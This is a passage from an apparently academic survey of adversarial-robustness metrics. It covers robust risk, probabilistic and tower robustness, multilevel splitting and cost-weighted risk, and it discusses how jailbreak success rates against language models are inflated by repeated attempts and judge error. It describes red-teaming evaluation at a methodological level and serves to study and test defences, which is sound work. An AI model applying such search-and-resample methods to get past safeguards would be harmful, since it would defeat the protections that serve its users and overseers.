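Changing a text can change its correct label. *AtomEval* (2026) examines systems that check claims against evidence and finds that the raw attack success rate is greatly inflated. Many of the counted successes altered what the claim asserted, so the original label no longer applied. Removing them changed which methods and systems looked stronger. This resembles altering a handwritten digit until people read it as a different one, except that no perturbation budget limits the change to the text.

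Search effort also affects the comparison. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares a text-scoring model before and after adversarial training. The training appeared to reduce the attack success rate much more under a small search than under one allowed up to 16 times as many candidates. *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark of decision models, ran all its attack methods on four groups of texts. On those groups, the method with the highest success rate also made the most queries on average. The benchmark did not equalise the number of queries, so the ranking partly reflects effort.

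*DecisionRobust* also sent the same requests more than once and sometimes got different decisions. This happened less often than the combined attacks succeeded in every group of data, but some apparent successes could still have occurred without any change to the input.

#### One attempt or several hundred

Random answers are a larger problem for language models that generate text, where an attack usually counts as successful if the model gives a response it should have refused to give. Robust 0-1 risk assumes a fixed function that either fails at a given input or doesn't. If a model's response varies between attempts, the success rate depends on how many attempts the tester makes.

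*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a published comparison in which a new method had a success rate of 0.89 and an older one 0.31. The new method chose the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while the older one got a single response. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 independent attempts succeeds with probability $1-0.99^{392}$, or 98%. The two rates therefore estimate different quantities, and a larger test set would not make them comparable.

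Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how much repetition alone increases the success rate. They took requests from another study, which had reported a success rate of 0.31 for one model when each request was sent once and unaltered. Sending each unaltered request 50 times, with the randomness of the responses set high, gave a rate of 0.83. The best method in the earlier study reached 0.88, also with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but most of that method's apparent advantage over a single request may have come from the number of attempts.

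#### Errors by the judge

For a classifier, the evaluator only has to compare two labels. For a language model, someone or something has to judge whether each response counts as a success, and judges make mistakes. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and $u$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected reported rate is

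$$t\,\alpha+u\,(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true rate of 0.5, and a judge that correctly classifies about 80% of the responses from each. The reported rates are 0.46 and 0.60 because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, with $t=0.76$ and $u=0.16$ for the first and $t=0.9$ and $u=0.3$ for the second. An evaluator who measured $t$ and $u$ separately for each system could correct the bias, since $(0.46-0.16)/(0.76-0.16)$ and $(0.60-0.30)/(0.90-0.30)$ both equal 0.5. Search error can only make a success rate too low, but judge error can make it too low or too high, so a reported rate is not necessarily a lower bound on the true one.

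*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the choice of judge affects the measured attack success rate by applying eight automated judges to the same 1,040 responses, half from each of two language models. The success rates for a single model ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human annotator's labels gave 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. Changing the cutoff on one judge's five-point scale lowered its overall rate from 4.6% to 1.3%.

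Two of the eight judges disagreed about which model was more vulnerable. One gave the two models rates of 4.4% and 1.9%, and the other gave them 3.5% and 7.7%. The first judge's difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the other six judges put the models within one percentage point of each other. Large differences were consistent across judges, with all eight finding that the same one of two test methods succeeded more often, by at least 58 percentage points. The human labels came from one person, so they are a reference point rather than ground truth.

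Even an accurately measured success rate may be weak evidence of whether a model is safe. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) points out that the rate depends on the test procedure, the scoring rule and the sampling as well as the model. A procedure is informative only if it succeeds more often against unsafe models than against safe ones. Suppose it succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. An unsuccessful test then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by 9, because that result is nine times as likely for a safe model. If the procedure still succeeds against 90% of unsafe models but also against 85% of safe ones, an unsuccessful test divides the odds by only 1.5, and five independent ones by about 7.6. Kaur's percentages are illustrative, and measuring real ones would require models already known to be safe or unsafe.

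## Whether these are the ideal measures

Most common robustness metrics either estimate robust 0-1 risk and adversarial frequency or summarise distances that the frequency curve already contains. That makes it tempting to treat these two as the ideal measures, but doing so requires accepting four premises:

- A measure of robustness should not depend on a particular attack or test set.
- One harmful perturbation within the budget is enough for an input to fail.
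- Inputs should count in proportion to how often they occur.
- All failures should count equally.

### Independence from any one attack or test set

Robust risk stays the same when someone invents a better attack, as it should, because the classifier is no less robust than before. Robust accuracy under a stated attack can fall. Fixing the population, norm and budget also makes claims testable. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that a defence needs a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, because without one its claims are often either unfalsifiable or trivially easy to falsify. For example, an attack that succeeds on 3,200 of 10,000 random test images is strong evidence against a claim that robust risk is below 30% at 8/255.

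The obvious objection is that the robust risk usually can't be determined. Mu and Lim (2025) complain in *Get Global Guarantees* that the gap between the bounds from attacks and certificates is often too wide for either bound to be informative. For De Palma's adversarially trained network at 8/255, the robust risk could be anywhere from 58% to nearly 100%.

A deeper objection is that robust risk counts failures that no attacker could find. Suppose a network changes its answer only when the lowest bits of 128 colour values match a secret pattern, and attackers cannot inspect the network. Every image then has a harmful perturbation that changes each colour value by at most one step, so the robust risk is 100%. But an attacker testing a billion patterns per second would need about $10^{22}$ years to try them all.

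Robust risk exaggerates the danger when the failures it counts are out of an attacker's reach, but it is hard to know when that is so. The guided denoiser looked robust until a better attack reduced its accuracy to zero. An evaluator can report how many failures a stated amount of computation finds, but that number depends on the attacks available at the time. The premise that reachability matters is therefore sound for choosing what to estimate, though it does not guarantee that anyone can estimate it well.

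### One harmful perturbation is enough

An attacker who can search for perturbations needs only one harmful one, so the harmless ones around it offer little protection. This is the best reason to count an input as a failure if any harmful perturbation exists.

An adversary searches for inputs that a classifier gets wrong, whereas random noise produces them only by chance. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue that requiring robustness to every nearby input is too strict when there is no adversary, because some of those inputs hardly ever occur. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, give the example of a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving vehicle. Nobody is likely to train one that never fails, so the manufacturer needs to know whether failures are rare enough.

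#### The share of harmful perturbations

Probabilistic robustness replaces the question of whether a harmful perturbation exists with the question of how common such perturbations are. It requires a probability distribution over perturbations, such as the uniform distribution within the budget. The harmful share around an input is then

$$v(x,y)=\Pr_{\delta}\big[f(x+\delta)\neq y\big].$$

Webb and colleagues estimate this quantity for one input at a time and call it the probability of violation. For adversarial examples, they compare the output with the classifier's own label for the original input, as in adversarial frequency.

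Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, turn the harmful share into a risk over the population by choosing a tolerance level $\tau$ and counting an input as a failure only if its share exceeds that level:

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[v(x,y)>\tau\big].$$

With a tolerance of 1%, an input passes if 0.5% of its perturbations are harmful and fails if 2% are. Setting the tolerance to zero gives almost the same measure as robust risk, except that it does not count harmful perturbations whose total probability is zero, such as a single point in a continuous range.

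Mangal and colleagues define the term differently. They draw pairs of inputs from the population, keep those that lie close together, and require the network's outputs to be similarly close for nearly all these pairs. This definition doesn't require inventing a noise distribution, but it suits only data in which close pairs occur, and two independently chosen photographs will almost never lie within 8/255 of each other.

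#### How far the two verdicts can diverge

Suppose a classifier's decision boundary is flat near a CIFAR-10 image and lies at an L2 distance of half the budget. The image is not robust, because moving it straight across the boundary changes its predicted label within the budget.

In 3,072 dimensions, a perturbation drawn uniformly from the L2 ball has a component towards the boundary with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or 1.8%, of the radius. Crossing the boundary would take about 28 standard deviations. If the boundary lies at a fraction $t$ of the radius in $d$ dimensions, the share of perturbations that cross it is at most $e^{-dt^2/2}$. Here $t = 1/2$, so the bound is below $10^{-166}$, and the exact share is about $10^{-194}$. Robust risk still counts the image as a failure, although this share is below any tolerance an evaluator could plausibly choose.

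With a tolerance of 1%, the image would fail only if its distance to the boundary were less than about 4% of the budget. Even with a tolerance of $10^{-15}$, the distance would have to be less than about 14% of the budget.

This calculation helps interpret a theorem by Robey and colleagues about two Gaussian classes and an L2 budget. For any fixed positive tolerance, the best linear classifier's probabilistic risk exceeds the lowest possible standard risk by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt d$, whereas the gap does not vanish at zero tolerance. They conclude that probabilistic robustness largely avoids the trade-off between accuracy and robustness in high dimensions.

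That is correct, but partly because the requirement gets weaker as the dimension grows. Suppose the class means are 4 standard deviations apart, the budget is 0.5 and there are 3,072 dimensions. The standard risk is then 2.3%, the probabilistic risk at a tolerance of 1% is 2.4%, and the robust risk is 6.7%. An attacker can still cause all the failures that the tolerance excludes.

For sensor noise, the share of perturbations that are harmful is negligible at $10^{-166}$ but may not be at $10^{-5}$, since a camera taking 30 frames a second would produce about one failure an hour if the noise were independent between frames. For an attacker who can follow gradients, the distance to the boundary matters much more than the share. The share does affect an attacker who only guesses at random, but that attacker can keep trying. If 1% of perturbations are harmful, 300 guesses have a 95% chance of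 including a harmful one, so a tolerance of 1% offers little protection.

#### Adaptive multilevel splitting

Plain random sampling is impractical for estimating a tiny harmful share, because a share of $10^{-12}$ would produce an average of one failure per trillion samples. Webb and colleagues use adaptive multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. They apply it to the margin loss, which is positive when the label has changed.

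1. Draw $N$ perturbed inputs at random and calculate the margin loss of each.
2. Set a level that only the highest 10% of the losses reach. If this level is above zero, use zero instead.
3. Multiply the running estimate, which starts at 1, by the share of samples that reach the level.
4. Discard the other samples and copy the survivors at random until there are $N$ again.
5. Move each copy by many small random steps, and reject any step that leaves the budget or falls below the level. This spreads the copies over the region above the level.
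6. Return to step 2 with the new samples, and stop when the level reaches zero.

If five rounds each keep 10% of the samples and 30% reach zero in the sixth, the estimate is $0.1^5\times0.3$, or three in a million. The number of rounds grows logarithmically as the event gets rarer, while plain sampling needs ten times as many samples for an event ten times rarer.

If no harmful perturbation exists, the level never reaches zero. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the estimate drops below a chosen minimum and report it as zero.

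They tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. The benchmark contains 500 properties, and exact verification had shown that 172 of them can be violated. Splitting found violations for all 172 and correctly reported none for the other 328. Plain sampling missed the eight rarest violations, even with ten billion samples per property. A typical run took about 3 seconds with splitting and 3 minutes with plain sampling. On a CIFAR-100 network with about two million parameters, the two methods agreed where plain sampling was feasible, and splitting took 5 to 15 minutes, compared with about an hour for plain sampling.

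Webb and colleagues also tracked a digit classifier as it was trained for provable robustness at L-infinity budgets of up to 0.1. On 50 test digits, the harmful share fell at a budget of 0.2, but at 0.3 it started to rise after about 20 passes through the training data. The certificates could not show this, because computing them at these larger budgets took too much memory.

In that experiment, the minimum was $e^{-250}$, or about $10^{-109}$. With the same minimum, the method would return zero for the CIFAR-10 image whose boundary lies halfway to the edge. Webb and colleagues accept that, against an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest failure may matter more than how common failures are.

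#### Networks that pass one test and fail the other

Robey and colleagues designed a training method for probabilistic robustness. It samples random perturbations of each image and trains on the average loss over the worst few per cent of them. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. An image passes the last test if the network labels at least 99% of its random perturbations correctly.

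| Training method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD | Images that pass at 1% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 1.25% | 79.17% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.38% | 47.07% | 82.32% |
| Adversarial (DALE) | 84.83% | 50.02% | 82.90% |
| Robey and colleagues' method | 93.82% | 0.71% | 88.55% |

Their network has the highest probabilistic robustness of the four and the lowest accuracy under attack. On handwritten digits, its probabilistic robustness was 98.54%, compared with 98.34% for the PGD-trained network, but its accuracy under attack was 26.03%, compared with 94.45%.

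In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They compare 229 networks and report that adversarial training usually improves probabilistic robustness more than methods designed for that purpose. They suggest that Robey and colleagues' code is inconsistent because it includes images that the network mislabels before any perturbation. But Robey and colleagues' definition covers all inputs and compares the output with the correct label, so these images belong in the calculation and normally count as failures.

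Much of the disagreement comes from the denominator. *PRBench* reports the share of correctly labelled images that pass, and multiplying this by the accuracy on unaltered images gives the share of all images. The table shows this conversion for one CIFAR-10 architecture at a budget of 0.03 and a tolerance of 1%.

| Training method | Correct when unaltered | Pass, among correct images | Correct and pass, among all images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
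|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 89.82% | 85.2% | 0% |
| Random noise | 94.17% | 94.90% | 89.4% | 0% |
| Robey and colleagues' method | 89.91% | 92.56% | 83.2% | About 0% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 98.01% | 82.2% | 46.34% |

Adversarial training has the best figure among correctly labelled images but the worst among all images. Attack success rates can mislead in the same way. But under larger noise, adversarial training has a lead large enough to outweigh its lower standard accuracy. At a budget of 0.12, the adversarially trained network keeps the correct label for 94.85% of random perturbations of the images it labels correctly, compared with 70.48% for the noise-trained network.

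#### Tower robustness

The tolerance level is a weak point of Robey and colleagues' definition, because the score depends on it and nothing in the definition determines its value. Mu and Lim object that raising the tolerance inflates the score. Their alternative, tower robustness, is the probability that the classifier is right when both the input and the perturbation are random:

$$T=\Pr_{(x,y),\,\delta}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big]=1-\mathbb{E}\big[v(x,y)\big].$$

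The name comes from the tower law, which states that averaging over perturbations for each input and then over inputs gives the overall average.

Tower robustness is easy to interpret but doesn't show how failures are distributed across inputs. Suppose one classifier mislabels every perturbation of 1% of inputs and no perturbations of the other inputs, while another mislabels 1% of the perturbations of every input. Both have a tower robustness of 99%, but the robust risk is 1% for the first and 100% for the second.

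Tower robustness is the same quantity as accuracy under random noise, which researchers were already reporting. Robey and colleagues measured it with 100 random perturbations per image and obtained 91.31% for their ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but an attack reduced the network's accuracy to 1.25%. High tower robustness is therefore not evidence that a classifier is safe against an attacker.

Mu and Lim derive bounds on tower robustness from tests at a tolerance level. Leaving out the errors of those tests, if a share $q$ of inputs passes at tolerance $\tau$, then

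$$(1-\tau)\,q\ \le\ T\ \le\ 1-\tau(1-q).$$

With $q=0.9$ and $\tau=0.1$, tower robustness lies between 81% and 99%. Direct sampling is much more precise. Testing one random perturbation of each of 10,000 random inputs gives an unbiased estimate with a margin of at most 1.36 points. The bounds are more useful for comparison with older results. Mu and Lim also show that certified accuracy is a lower bound on tower robustness. On CIFAR-10, their highest lower limit was just over 90.6%, for Robey and colleagues' training method. PGD training was second, at slightly above 80%.

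Their argument for replacing an approximate statistical test with an exact one includes a mistaken example. After 2 failures in 30 samples, the approximate test gives a lower confidence limit of 1.53%, which is evidence that the harmful share is above 1%. They report that this test leads to the wrong conclusion that the share is at most 1%. The exact test also supports a share above 1%, since a share of 1% would produce two or more failures only 3.6% of the time.

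#### Cumulative robustness functions

Another way to avoid choosing a tolerance is to report the result at every tolerance. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, define the cumulative robustness function as the share of inputs whose harmful share is at most $t$:

$$C(t)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[v(x,y)\le t\big].$$

This is the cumulative distribution function of the harmful share, just as adversarial frequency is one for the distance to a label change. It distinguishes the two classifiers that both have a tower robustness of 99%. For the first, the curve starts at 99% and reaches 100% only at $t=1$. For the second, it jumps from 0% to 100% at $t=0.01$.

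Running multilevel splitting on every input would take too long, so Li and colleagues combine it with a faster estimate. They test 200 random perturbations of each input and record the mean and standard deviation of the margin loss. If the losses followed a normal distribution, these two numbers would determine the share of harmful perturbations. They then run splitting on a subset of inputs, fit a line relating the two estimates on a logarithmic scale, and use it to correct the faster estimates for the remaining inputs.

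They tried this on a classifier of handwritten characters, using a generative model to produce as many new characters as they needed. An input failed if the classifier's own label changed. The table gives the average over 30 runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Method | Inputs | Time | $C(10^{-5})$ | $C(10^{-10})$ | $C(10^{-15})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 25 | 7,357 s | 96.7% (4.5) | No estimate | No estimate |
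| Splitting on every input | 70 | 7,262 s | 94.9% (2.7) | 87.6% (3.5) | 76.4% (4.7) |
| Splitting on 60, line for the rest | 800 | 6,878 s | 95.0% (0.4) | 86.4% (0.9) | 73.5% (2.8) |

The combined method covers over ten times as many inputs as splitting alone in slightly less time. The share of inputs that pass falls from 95% at a tolerance of $10^{-5}$ to about 74% at $10^{-15}$.

Even the strictest of these tolerances is far weaker than a worst-case test. For a linear classifier with weights of equal size on these 784-pixel images, a harmful share of $10^{-15}$ under uniform L-infinity noise means that an attacker can reach the boundary with about a sixth of the budget. An input passes if its boundary is farther away than that, even if an attacker could still reach it within the full budget. The fitted line is also reliable only if typical perturbations predict the rare ones, which may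 not hold for a small isolated pocket of failures.

#### When nobody knows the noise

Every measure based on the harmful share requires a distribution over perturbations. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluators rarely know this distribution and often use uniform or Gaussian noise only for illustration. It proposes reporting the result for the most harmful distribution in a set of possible ones.

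Wang and colleagues prove that if the set includes every distribution within the budget, the result is exactly one minus the robust risk, because one of those distributions puts all its probability on a harmful perturbation, if one exists. An evaluator who knows only the maximum size of the noise therefore ends up with robust risk, even without an attacker. An engineer who has measured a camera's noise can rule out most distributions, and the harmful share is then the better guide to how often the system will fail. In practice, they search only among mixtures of Gaussian distributions, so their method may miss the most harmful distribution.

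The harmful share can sometimes stand in for distance. In *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020) look for the largest budget at which the share stays below a small threshold. They report that this budget correlates strongly with the perturbation sizes that attacks need. One would expect a correlation if boundaries are nearly flat, because a closer boundary then cuts off a larger share.

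With curved boundaries, the order can reverse. Baluta and colleagues give an example with two classifiers, in which the one whose nearest failure is further away mislabels most of the surrounding ball. They note that the other classifier is the better choice for randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. A single perturbation that fools the base classifier does not change that vote.

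### Weighting inputs by how often they occur

Robust risk weights inputs by frequency, so it gives the fraction of inputs on which a system is wrong or open to manipulation. For a system that receives a million images a day, a robust risk of 5% means about 50,000 such images daily. This is the right measure when attackers have to work with whatever input they are given.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, describe such an attacker, who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get that particular video past a copyright filter. Even here, a small norm budget poorly describes what the attacker can do, because viewers will put up with obvious cropping or a video filmed from a television screen.

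Other attackers choose their starting input. A spammer may want to get any advertisement through a filter, not one particular message. Someone trying to control a voice assistant can use any recording that sounds innocent, such as a voicemail or a television advertisement. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish attackers who need an input with certain content, those who need one that doesn't look suspicious, and those who can use any input.

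Robust risk understates what these attackers can achieve. If an attacker can try $k$ random inputs and knows when one works, the probability of at least one success is

$$1-(1-R_{\text{rob}})^k.$$

If the robust risk is 5%, an attacker who draws 60 inputs at random has at least a 95% chance of finding one that the classifier misclassifies or can be made to misclassify. An attacker who can choose any input may not need a perturbation, because an input that the classifier already misclassifies is enough.

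Robust risk still affects how much work such an attacker has to do. Finding a failure takes an average of 20 random inputs at a risk of 5% and 200 at a risk of 0.5%. This difference matters if the defender limits attempts or notices repeated ones, but much less if the attacker can search in private with a copy of the classifier or knows which unusual inputs are likely to fail. In the extreme case, the attacker succeeds if any failing input exists, and one does for almost every practical classifier.

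Another measure could weight inputs by how often attackers use them, but Gilmer and colleagues explain that this works only against attackers who do not adapt. An attack procedure that ignores the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs, which the defender can sample and train on. If the procedure depends on the model, changing the model changes the distribution, so a measurement based on past attacks may not apply to future ones.

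### Counting all failures equally

Robust risk counts all failures equally, so it is a probability, and evaluators do not have to agree on how serious each mistake is. But mistakes can have very different consequences, and some attackers benefit only from particular mistakes. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) gives the example of an intruder trying to fool face recognition at a secure facility. The intruder gets in only if the system identifies them as someone who has access.

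Suppose evaluators test two such systems on 1,000 strangers. An intruder can make system A mistake 10 of them for staff and another 100 only for other strangers. For system B, the numbers are 30 and 40. A has the higher robust risk, 11% against 7%, but B would let in three times as many intruders.

If $C(y,j)$ is the cost of giving label $j$ to an input whose correct label is $y$, the natural generalisation of robust risk is the expected worst-case cost:

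$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}C\big(y,f(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

Robust 0-1 risk is robust risk with a loss of 1 for every mistake and 0 for every correct answer. Robust risk assumes that the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible, which may be too pessimistic if the attacker has a different goal. For example, an intruder wants the classifier to open a facility's door, even if some other mistake would do the facility more harm.

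The usual defence of counting all errors equally is that it makes results comparable. But a hospital and a photo-sorting service would judge the seriousness of the same errors differently, so a single published figure cannot suit both. Evaluators can record which wrong labels an attack can produce for each input, so that users can decide how much each error counts. This requires a separate search for each wrong label, since an attack that stops at the first mistake may miss a more serious one.

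Webb and colleagues suggest choosing the distribution over perturbations so that more damaging violations get more weight. The result would then no longer be the probability of failure under the noise that actually occurs.

Adversarial severity does not solve the problem of unequal costs, because it measures how large a change is needed, not what happens afterwards. It is useful when large changes are harder for an attacker to make or easier for a defender to notice. Suppose the chance that a change goes unnoticed falls steadily from 100% at size zero to 0% at the budget, and the attacker always uses the smallest change that works. The probability that an attack on a random input both works and goes unnoticed is then

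$$\mathrm{AF}(f,\varepsilon)\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{AS}(f,\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

For the five images with distances of 1, 3, 8, 12 and 30 steps, a budget of 8 gives a combined figure of $0.6\times(1-4/8)=0.3$. Raising the third distance from 8 to 9, which made severity alone look worse, leaves the combined figure at 0.3. Raising the second distance from 3 to 5 lowers it to 0.25, as an improvement should. A stop sign that can be misread as a speed limit sign still counts the same as one that can be misread as a yield sign, if both take a change of the same size.
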